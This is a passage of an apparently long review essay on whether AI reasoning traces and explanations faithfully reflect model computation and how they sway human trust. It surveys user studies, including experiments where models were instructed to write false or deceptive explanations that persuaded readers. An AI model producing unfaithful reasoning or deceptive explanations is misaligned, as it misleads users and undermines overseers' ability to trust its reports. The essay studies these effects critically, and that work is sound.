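If a reasoning trace showed users how a system reached its answer, they should be able to tell from reading it which earlier steps each later step depended on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 grade-school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model generate a later sentence again. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they counted it as dependent on the deleted one. Another language model judged whether the meaning had changed, and the researchers kept only clear cases. The models always picked the most probable next token, so random variation could not explain a change.

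Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the trace up to the target and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which changed the target when removed. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin without that sentence. On average, they picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. A scientific background, experience with AI and extra time on a question made no significant difference.

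Participants scored higher on R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%). The Qwen score is worse than guessing, which suggests that participants were drawn to particular wrong options.

Participants were also often wrong when they agreed. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same option. The paper's main text gives the accuracy of the majority choice on these questions as 40%, or ten correct. The abstract gives 42%, but no whole number of questions out of 25 comes to that. Guessing would have produced about six correct choices.

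Levy and colleagues conclude that the story people construct from a trace fundamentally diverges from the model's process, but their opening example supports a narrower claim. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The obvious choice is the earlier sentence that gives this distance, but the correct one is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model continued with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. The order and wording changed, but nothing suggests that the calculation did. Deleting the sentence with the distance did not change the target, presumably because the model could still find the distance in the problem. A reader who chose the sentence with the distance had recognised where the trace first mentions it, but not what prompted the model to repeat it at that point.

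Repetition causes the same trouble in a problem about sheep. Most participants chose the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, the fact that the target uses. But the trace contains that fact twice, so deleting one copy had no effect. Always picking the most probable token may exaggerate other effects. If two continuations are almost equally likely, removing a filler phrase can switch the model from one to the other, changing the wording completely even though the underlying computation has barely changed.

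A problem about buying glasses is harder to dismiss. R1 reached $64 and wrote "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted "Okay, let's see" from the start of the trace, the model went straight to stating the total. Most participants had picked a line of arithmetic instead. A user might well want to know whether a model stops to check its work, and here that depended on a phrase most readers would skip. This fits the argument in *State over Tokens* that a model may use its trace differently from how a person reads it.

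The experiment is good evidence that people cannot tell by reading which sentences affect the next one, at least in these two models' traces. It is not evidence that they misunderstand the calculation, because the researchers scored changes to the next sentence rather than the final answer. In a test closer to what users need, people would try to identify which steps affect the final answer.

### Genuine and false explanations

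A less demanding test is whether people notice when an explanation is false. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using AI assistants to choose a headline. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assistants' responses in eleven styles. Some responses gave no reasons, some explained the choice before or after making it, and some gave a purposely false explanation, as instructed.

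When participants rated each response separately, they rated false explanations as highly as ordinary ones. Agreement with "I trust this assistant" averaged close to 4 out of 5, with no significant difference between any of the styles. Participants ranked false explanations lower when comparing responses side by side. Chat products normally show one response at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to everyday use.

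The ratings are weaker evidence of deception than they first appear. Participants did not rate responses with explanations differently from responses without them, so they may simply have approved of everything. The task also had no right answer and nothing at stake. The "genuine" explanations were just those the models gave when not told to lie, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed these were accurate.

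The rankings also do not show that people can detect unfaithfulness. Participants had no access to the models' computation, so they could only judge how plausible the texts sounded. A purposely false explanation probably reads as odd or irrelevant, but one that sounded as sensible as an ordinary explanation would very likely have ranked as high.

One style had no explanation but opened with a claim that the assistant had thought carefully. Participants ranked it below the explanations, including the false ones, and some said that such claims made them trust the response less. Claiming to have thought carefully seems to persuade people less than text that looks like reasoning.

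### Specialists make the same inference

To find out how researchers use reasoning traces, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers whose abstracts mention chain of thought, dated from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025. They had GPT-4o sort the papers, using only excerpts, by how much each relied on traces as explanations. GPT-4o had to classify a paper as depending on faithful traces if a method, a safety argument or another central claim would fail if traces were proven not to reflect the model's computation.

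By this measure, 21.7% of the papers did, and the monthly share did not decline over the period. Another 15.2% presented traces to readers as explanations without building anything on them. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can cause serious harm, with 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous robots. A typical medical system of this kind takes a slice of a chest scan, predicts whether the patient has lung cancer, and adds a step-by-step rationale. Its developers then describe it as more transparent than a system that gives only the prediction.

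The overall figure is probably too high. When the researchers rated 100 of the papers, they disagreed with GPT-4o about ten it had classed as dependent on faithful traces. Most of these used traces inside a method, for instance as a training signal, without claiming that the traces explained anything. At its overall rate, GPT-4o would have flagged about 22 papers per 100, so nearly half of its positive ratings may be wrong. The true share could be nearer one in eight, unless GPT-4o also missed some dependent papers. The researchers did additional manual checks in the high-stakes fields, so the medical count may be more reliable, but 35 papers is a small sample.

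Interpretability researchers seem more careful. Of 276 papers with interpretability as a central goal, 165 did not involve chain of thought, and only 20 used it as the means of interpretation.

The survey suggests that at least a sizeable minority of specialists have treated traces as an account of the process, much like the participant who appreciated seeing the chatbot's "thought process". Relying on traces can still be reasonable, since a researcher may have tested them first or need only an occasional warning sign.

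### The dispute over the word "thinking"

Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to stop calling these tokens thoughts or reasoning traces. They argue that the terms are wishful, have little evidence behind them and create false confidence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, quoted in Quanta Magazine, made a similar complaint in 1976 when he warned against "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND may mislead first himself and then others. McDermott advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

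DeepSeek's researchers reported that R1 sometimes wrote "aha" in the middle of a trace, as if it had suddenly realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person's "aha" marks a change of internal state, whereas the model's next step differs from the previous one only in having one more token to process. The word therefore doesn't prove that the model realised something. But something may still have changed, since some part of the computation made "aha" more likely than the alternatives, and the word can influence what follows.

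Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained small models to solve mazes using the written steps of a standard search algorithm, which a program can check. In some training sets, they paired each maze with the steps for a different one. The models solved mazes well whether all the steps were correct or all were swapped, and did worse only when the two were mixed. A consistent format apparently mattered more than correct content. They also found that the length of the written steps is a poor guide to effort. A model trained on complicated mazes wrote extremely long traces for open grids with no walls to avoid.

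These were small models trained on one formal task, so the results do not show that the content of a large model's trace has no effect on its answer. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, inserting a single sentence usually removed Einstein from the list.

Defenders of the word "reasoning" point to what the systems can do. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and dismissed earlier critical results from Apple as the product of a training quirk in now-obsolete models. Another defence, described by Barez and colleagues, is that the model needs the intermediate text to solve hard problems. On this view the trace is the work itself rather than a report of it, like thinking on paper. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that models imitate the way people write out their reasoning. Passages that make sense to a reader may do so by accident,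 and may become rarer as developers train models on outcomes alone.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Solving an open problem in geometry is evidence that a system can reason, in some useful sense, but not that the text beside the answer records how it did so. The thinking-on-paper defence applies only to the raw trace, while the panels in the large American companies' products show at most a summary that the model never used. A company could therefore label the panel "summary of generated text" without conceding anything about its model's abilities.

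Some people who know all this keep the word as shorthand. The Quanta Magazine essay compares it to "horsepower", which nobody takes to mean that an engine contains horses. The comparison works for readers who already know roughly what an engine is. But chatbot users often lack a clear idea of how the system produces its responses, according to research by Brachman and colleagues that Cox and colleagues cite, so they have little reason to suspect that the label is a figure of speech.

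## Why does an explanation carry more authority than other generated text?

People who take a "thinking" panel for a record of the model's thinking have an obvious reason to trust the answer more. But even a short justification that isn't presented as a record can make people more likely to believe the answer, and it is less clear why it should. A second doctor's agreement with a diagnosis counts because she might have disagreed. But the same model usually produces both the answer and the explanation, and if a user asks why it answered B, it will usually argue for B whether or not B is right.

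Some of the confidence that an explanation adds may be justified for readers who check the argument, but explanations also make people more confident in false claims.

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 1,192 people in the United States. Each participant rated 20 headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise the rating. About half saw only a verdict, such as "This is false". The others also saw a short reason written by GPT-3. Half of the feedback was wrong.

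A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, over 40% in each case. Because the researchers randomly assigned participants to see verdicts with or without reasons, the reasons very likely caused the difference. The researchers had selected the explanations for quality, so these figures apply to fairly well-made false explanations.

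The claim in the paper's title is less well supported. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones, but the researchers had not pre-registered that comparison, and it measures the size of a change, not its direction. Someone who already believes a true headline can't raise their rating much when an honest explanation agrees with it. The paper also mislabels one of its trivia examples. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. That error does not affect the figures for headlines.

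### The mere form of a reason

One possible cause is that people respond to the form of a reason without weighing its content. The classic evidence is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which experimenters at a New York university asked 120 people who were about to use a copying machine to let them go first. Some people heard no reason, some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and others heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which is true of anyone using a copier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

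| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a request if it comes with any reason at all. When the favour is larger, they pay attention to the reason. On this account, empty explanations from a chatbot should be most persuasive when the user has little to lose by accepting the answer, as with many everyday questions.

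The percentages come from small groups. For the small favour, 9 of 15 people agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 agreed when given an empty reason. An exact test on those two groups gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Langer and colleagues got a significant result by comparing both groups that heard a reason with the group that heard none. For the large favour, the advantage of a real reason was not significant at that threshold either. One of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis.

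Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the copier experiment with other reasons. People agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. If any reason were enough, the two should have worked equally well. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, included the original requests but did not reproduce the original pattern. Folkes concluded that people do process what they hear. The original finding is still popular. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counted 1,514 citations of the original study, 55 of them from 2023, and quoted some that mention it without scepticism.

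Results for software are also mixed. Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in a system that recommended healthy choices. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that users found the system more trustworthy when it gave a real explanation, and that an empty explanation had the same effect.

Shymanski and colleagues ran a related experiment on a task unfamiliar to most people, choosing the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. They divided 189 participants equally into three groups. After each practice question, one group read why an age was best, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group read statements that added no information, such as "claiming at 70 produces the most benefits." The third group got no explanation. In a later test without help, participants' answers were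 off by an average of 2.5 years after useful explanations, 3.1 after empty ones and 2.9 after none.

The two groups that had explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, even though only one group had learned something from them. But satisfaction is not the same as trust. The group with empty explanations was also no more satisfied with the practice session than the group with none, so the mere presence of explanatory text does not seem to have made people more satisfied with the session.

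The form of a reason also had little effect in a study of health advice. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people to rate ten health statements before and after seeing an AI verdict, which was wrong for half of the statements. Some participants saw only the verdict. Others also saw either a plausible explanation or an implausible one that was vague, supported the opposite conclusion, or discussed cats when the statement was about people.

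The AI's verdict alone moved 43% to 67% of participants towards its view, depending on the statement. Adding a plausible explanation made participants significantly more likely to shift towards that view on five of the ten statements, while an implausible one did so on only one. On three statements, most participants were right at first and then received wrong advice. In all three cases, the majority stayed right when the AI gave only its verdict but became wrong when it added a plausible explanation.

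In the copier study, an empty reason worked as well as a real one for a small favour, but in the health study a bad reason worked about as well as no reason. One difference is that "because I have to make copies" is redundant but fits the situation, whereas a remark about cats is out of place. The form of a reason may be enough when nothing in the text attracts attention, which is a much weaker claim than that people ignore content. Much of an explanation's apparent authority also comes from the verdict, so a study needs a verdict-only group to separate the two effects.

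### Easy reading and the feeling of understanding

A fluent explanation is easy to follow, and people may mistake following the text for understanding the system. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants rated their understanding lower after trying to write out how a device works.

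Explanations of AI can produce a similar illusion. According to Shymanski and colleagues, Chromik and colleagues (2021) gave users explanations of individual decisions that were not enough to understand the system. The users, especially those without expertise in the subject, overrated their understanding, then rated it lower after taking a test on it.

The reply about carrying in 36 + 59 could have the same effect in a chat, because readers who follow it understand only the school method, which they already knew. They would quickly notice the gap in their understanding if they had to predict what the model would do after someone altered one of its two parallel routes, but in ordinary use they never have to.

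This evidence concerns people's confidence in their own understanding. Someone who feels they understand a system will plausibly also believe its answers more, but neither study establishes this.

### Length and tone

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made readers more confident in a model's answers, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Trusting longer explanations makes sense with people, because someone who can speak about a topic in detail has usually spent time on it, and inventing consistent detail takes effort. But a language model can easily extend almost any explanation, so length is no longer a reliable sign of knowledge. Explanations don't have to be long to persuade, however. Danry and colleagues' false explanations were short and did not differ significantly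 in word count from the honest ones.

People also judge one another by how confident they sound. To separate the effect of tone from that of reasoning, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied the two independently. They took 400 moral scenarios, each an image with a short text, and had a model explain step by step whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some explanations intact and, in others, removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. They also reworded the explanations to sound hedged, neutral or confident. Each of 800 participants saw one explanation and first answered whether it contained an error.

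| Version of the explanation | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust in system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants reported errors less often when the tone was more confident, with rates of 50.4% for hedged explanations, 47.0% for neutral ones and 40.5% for confident ones. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or stated trust. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these rates seem to include the intact explanations, because they are close to the average over all four versions and well below the rate for the flawed ones. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms on intact explanations.

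A confident tone hid some errors without a detectable increase in trust. Compared with a neutral tone, it lowered error reports on flawed explanations by only 6.5 percentage points. People who missed the error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the rating for intact explanations, while those who spotted it gave 1.99. Even if missing an error accounted for the full 1.13-point difference, the confident tone would raise average trust by only about 0.07, which an experiment of this size could not reliably detect. The result is compatible with tone having a small, indirect effect on trust, but it does not support the idea that confident wording greatly increases trust by itself.

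The missing steps matter more for the question of causal grounding. Participants noticed fewer than half of the missing steps, and trust fell much less than it did with contradictions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. But an explanation that leaves out what decided the answer also gives the reader nothing to notice, and these participants had just been asked to look for an error, a hint that ordinary users don't get.

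### Someone behind the text

Reasons also have a role in conversation that other statements lack. According to the philosopher Robert Brandom in *Making It Explicit* (1994), someone who asserts something takes on a responsibility to justify it if challenged and entitles others to rely on it. Suppose an engineer tells a colleague that a beam is strong enough because she checked the load calculations. The colleague can ask to see them, and if there are none, the engineer's reputation suffers. This risk gives her a reason not to make the claim lightly, so the colleague can reasonably give it some weight before checking.

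A reader may extend the same credit to a chatbot's explanation, particularly when it uses "I" and describes checking its work. When challenged, the chatbot will defend its explanation or apologise, but it has no professional standing to lose if its reasons turn out to be invented. The company that runs the chatbot may suffer if users notice many errors, but it did not check this explanation before the user saw it. People often misreport their reasons too, but they usually remain answerable for what they claimed.

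Some evidence suggests that an explanation's effect depends on who people think gave it. In a 2021 experiment by Bingjie Liu, described by Shymanski and colleagues, empty explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust when participants believed a human had given them, but not when they believed a machine had. Lee and colleagues (2022) found something similar in content moderation, where empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased but not AI moderators.

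Both results fit the idea that a reason carries more weight when a person takes responsibility for it. They also suggest that people don't automatically give machines the same credit, which conflicts with Eiband and colleagues' finding. Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and a system that chats in the first person may seem more like someone who can take responsibility for a claim. The conversational account is therefore plausible for current products, but it needs a direct test, such as presenting the same explanation in the first person and as an unsigned printout.

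Reputation could still protect users if they noticed when an explanation had misled them. Sergeeva and colleagues, reviewing research on advice, report that people heavily discount an adviser after a couple of bad suggestions, and that they lose even more trust in software than in a person after an obvious mistake. But a user who accepts a plausible false explanation may never learn that it was wrong, and so may go on trusting the system.

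### Explanations for wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 people each rated their trust in 40 answers to exam-style questions, 10 correct and 30 wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. A language model had written an explanation for every answer, and the researchers had removed the least convincing explanations. Participants also said what they had based their trust on, and in about 65% of trials they named the explanation. In those trials, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, and the difference was not significant.

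Those figures leave out many of the people who spotted the mistake, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong is likely to say they relied on their own knowledge. In trials where people said this, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The two kinds of trial together make up 85% of the wrong answers and 89% of the right ones, and pooling them gives a trust gap of roughly 0.4 points between wrong and right answers. That gap is still small, but it is several times the headline figure.

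The experiment also had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations raised trust, only that people who relied on them hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Trust in wrong answers was about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones, presumably because more participants could see for themselves that the answer was wrong. Fan and colleagues also found that trust on each question depended mainly on that question's explanation and little on earlier questions, although participants who repeatedly caught misleading explanations gradually lost trust.

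Readers resist bad arguments when they recognise them. Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically invalid if the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. Invalid explanations were 0.35 points less effective at making people believe false headlines, but made no significant difference for true headlines. People who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected.

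The implausible health explanations and the contradictions in the moral scenarios both suggest that explanations lose their influence when readers can see something wrong with them. This conclusion has better support than any account in which people ignore content altogether. But readers' ability to notice visible flaws offers little protection against an explanation that misreports how the model reached its answer, because such an explanation can be relevant, consistent and well argued.

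### When explanations lower trust

Explanations don't always make people trust a system more. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then showed them the same tweets with a program's labels and let them decide again. The program was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Participants saw either four highlighted words per tweet that had strongly influenced the program's decision, four highlighted words chosen at random, or no highlights. After exclusions, 286 participants remained across the nine combinations of accuracy and highlighting.

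Accuracy had the largest effect on stated trust, and highlights never increased it. For the most accurate program, average trust was 3.0 without highlights and 2.7 with either genuine or random ones. For the 76% program, genuine highlights made no difference, but random ones lowered trust from 2.6 to 2.2. Genuine highlights didn't give people a stronger feeling of understanding either, so showing an explanation doesn't always produce the illusion of explanatory depth.

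Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect human-like reasons and are put off when a program relies on statistical patterns instead. If so, the type of explanation matters, because highlighted words can expose an odd basis for a decision, while a language model's prose tends to give the reasons a person would give. Users could then trust a system less when it accurately describes an unfamiliar process than when it gives a conventional but false account. The random highlights do not test this, because they often looked senseless as well as being unfaithful. The researchers note that they did not test highlights that look meaningful but misrepresent the program.

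Participants' behavior also differed from the trust they reported. When the 97%-accurate program made a mistake, people who had seen genuine highlights changed a correct label to the program's wrong one in 36% of the possible cases, compared with 17% for random highlights and 6% for none. Each group had about 32 people, and each person had only one such mistake to follow, so the difference between genuine highlights and none is probably about ten people. Sergeeva and colleagues similarly found that stated trust in the health assistant was only weakly to moderately related to how far people changed their minds, and the relationship was weakest when the explanations were plausible. In the tweet experiment, genuine highlights made people more likely to copy the most accurate program's mistakes, although stated trust alone would have suggested that the highlights made people more cautious about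 it.

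## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Trusting an AI system more helps when its answers are right and hurts when they are wrong, so average trust is a poor measure of whether explanations work. Suppose two groups each judge 100 answers, half of them wrong. One group accepts 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while the other accepts 30 of each. Both groups accept 60 answers, so their average trust is the same, but the second group does no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

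Let $R$ be the share of right answers that people accept, and $W$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. Their *discrimination* is the difference:

$$D = R - W$$

In the example, discrimination is 60 percentage points in one group and zero in the other. It is also zero for someone who accepts every answer or rejects every answer. An informative explanation widens the gap between $R$ and $W$, whereas one that raises both equally makes people accept more answers without helping them tell which are right.

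Many studies report judgement accuracy, which is how often people accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. If $q$ is the share of the AI's answers that are right, then

$$\text{judgement accuracy} = qR + (1-q)(1-W)$$

Judgement accuracy can rise even if people get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, judgement accuracy rises by 8 points. If the AI is right half the time, accuracy doesn't change, and if it is right 30% of the time, accuracy falls by 4 points.

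Before chatbots became popular, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendations whether or not the AI was correct, as Palod and colleagues recount. Kim and colleagues later found the same effect with explanations written by language models.

A correlation between explanations and trust is therefore little evidence that explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies, mainly of systems that do not generate text, and found a correlation of 0.196. They call this moderate, but it corresponds to only about 4% of the variation in trust. Even a much stronger correlation could arise if explanations raised trust in right and wrong answers equally.

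### Five ways to present an exam answer

Palod and colleagues measured separately how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, expecting them to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the software drew the other four at random.

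Each of the five groups had about 25 people. One saw only R1's answer, and another also saw R1's full reasoning trace. A third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The other two saw arguments that DeepSeek V3 generated from only the question and R1's answer. One of these groups saw arguments that the answer was right, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted ($R$) | Wrong answers accepted ($W$) | Discrimination ($D$) | Judgement accuracy |
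|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

The paper's tables disagree slightly. The main results give a judgement accuracy of 53.8% for the answer alone and 60.4% with the trace. The figures above come from the appendix and match its counts. The main results also give precision, $P$, the share of accepted answers that were right. When half the answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is $W = R(1-P)/P$, where $R$ is the share of right answers they accepted. This is about 53% for the answer alone and 55% with the trace. On either set of figures, the trace made almost no difference to how many wrong answers people accepted.

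People who saw the reasoning trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and practically the same share of the wrong ones. If those figures are accurate, the trace was informative. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which calls reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative" and says they increase acceptance regardless of correctness. The one-sided argument fits that description slightly better, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but it also raised acceptance of right answers by about 14.

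Palod and colleagues' measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, supports the same conclusion. Someone accepting answers at random would score 50% on average. The answer-only group did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the trace and 40.9% for the two-sided arguments. In a footnote, the researchers suggest that the answer-only group did badly because its members knew little about the subject. But people were assigned to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little. Apart from chance, the most likely reason they did better is that the explanations helped.

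In Palod and colleagues' figures, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones when they saw either two-sided arguments or the summary than when they saw the answer alone. The improvements were smaller with the summary, but they still contradict the paper's claim that only two-sided arguments improved both.

### How much can 125 people show?

All these differences could be due to chance. Palod and colleagues compared each of the other groups with the two-sided group, so they never directly tested traces against the answer alone. If every judgement is treated as independent, the trace's advantage in discrimination is about 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −4 to +34. For acceptance of wrong answers, the difference is close to zero, but the interval extends about 14 points either way. So the study shows neither that traces inform people nor that they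 persuade without informing.

The evidence for two-sided arguments is also weaker than it looks. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between problems, the answer-only group had 28% lower odds of a correct judgement than the two-sided group (p = 0.032). But the paper also reports a raw accuracy difference of 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +17.0, which includes zero. A simple test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.15. The model's finding that people accepted more wrong answers after a one-sided argument than after a two-sided one has the same problem. These are two of fifteen comparisons, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons.

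These groups made about 200 judgements each, but a study would need roughly 700 per group to have a good chance of detecting a seven-point difference in accuracy.

Another reason for caution is that the two-sided arguments may have worked partly by making people more sceptical in general. In the paper's example, R1 has correctly solved an integral. The arguments against its answer list mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without any sign that R1 made them. Someone could write similar warnings about any answer. Compared with the one-sided argument, the two-sided version lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6. Discrimination was almost the same as with the trace, but people accepted fewer answers overall, which would be an advantage where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

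After judging each answer, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Participants therefore saw the less grounded text as the better account of how R1 had worked, although V3 had written it without seeing R1's reasoning.

It is possible to reconstruct from the published percentages how people who saw the trace treated right and wrong answers:

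| Reader's rating of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When people found the trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they did not find it helpful. Some of the unhelpful traces may have been visibly muddled, which would have warned people that the answer might be wrong. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have rated it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

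### Higher trust without better performance

A much larger experiment found little benefit from reasoning summaries. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people in the United States worked on ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with a chatbot's help. The researchers chose the problems so that each of the two models they used got five right. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw a full reasoning trace and could then press a button to see the answer.

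| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The comparison between the answer-only and summary groups is more reliable because both used GPT-5. Summaries significantly raised trust but left performance about the same. A substantial benefit is unlikely, since the 95% interval for the difference in score goes up to only about a quarter of a problem out of ten.

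These scores do not give $R$ and $W$ directly. Someone who copied all the model's answers would score 5, so an average of about 6 means people solved some problems the model got wrong. They may have followed all of its right answers, or rejected a few of those and solved more problems on their own. But if summaries had made people much better at telling when to follow the model, the scores should have gone up.

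Summaries did not help people recognise their own mistakes either. After each problem, participants rated their confidence in their own answer from 0 to 100. People who saw only answers were 6.5 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and the difference was 6.2 points for those who saw summaries.

People who saw full traces solved fewer problems than the other two groups, but it is unclear whether the traces caused this. Their chatbot ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, because GPT-5's full traces are not available. The two models had the same score on the ten problems, but Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that the models' wording and errors may differ. Participants could also ask follow-up questions, which GPT-5 may have answered better. Only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers meant the button to encourage people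 to think for themselves and argue that it should have improved performance, but some people may have worked out an answer from the trace and never checked it against the model's.

People's own descriptions suggest that many simply followed the model. In the full-trace group, 35% described using it as their main source of answers, and 21% described comparing its reasoning with their own. In the summary group, the figures were 28% and 29%. The groups differed in more than the length of the text, so these comments don't show that full traces make people more passive.

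### Does enjoying the chatbot make people overconfident?

All three groups overestimated their scores by about two problems. To find out why, Fernandes and colleagues used mediation analysis, the technique that Zaman and Srivastava applied to hints. They examined whether seeing the model's reasoning could lead people to overestimate their scores through trust, through hedonic appeal (their term for how interesting and exciting people found the system), or both.

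The strength of a route is the product of two numbers. One is how much the display raised the rating, and the other is how much overestimation increased with that rating when the display and the other rating stayed the same. For summaries, measured in standard deviations, the route through appeal is

$$0.45 \times 0.15 \approx 0.07$$

This is about 0.14 problems out of ten. The same calculation for trust gives $0.30 \times 0.09 \approx 0.03$, and the 0.09 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that appeal, not trust, leads people to overestimate themselves. They suggest that people mistake a smooth, engaging interaction for evidence of their own competence.

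The data do not clearly separate the two explanations. People who trusted the system also tended to enjoy using it, with a correlation of 0.65. Trust also had a significant effect when the researchers tested it by itself for the full-trace group. Participants gave their ratings after the task, so those who believed they had done well may have rated the chatbot more favourably.

The analysis gives little reason to think that reasoning displays make people overconfident by being enjoyable, mainly because seeing the model's reasoning hardly changed how well people thought they had done. On average, the full-trace group guessed a score of 7.91 and the answer-only group guessed 7.92. The full-trace group overestimated its score by more because it solved fewer problems. The summary group did not overestimate significantly more than the answer-only group. The analysis may still explain why some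 individuals are more overconfident than others.

### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

People sometimes have good reason to overrule an AI because they have information it lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether showing the AI's reasoning makes people less likely to overrule it in such cases. The researchers asked 752 people to decide whether to hire fictional candidates, using ratings for education and experience. For the last 20 of 40 candidates, participants also saw a rating for personality fit. The AI never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so.

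For each candidate, people made their own decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then decided again. Some saw a spinner indicating that the AI was thinking instead of any reasoning. Others saw the model's reasoning in a form the researchers had condensed, with either one line of argument or three.

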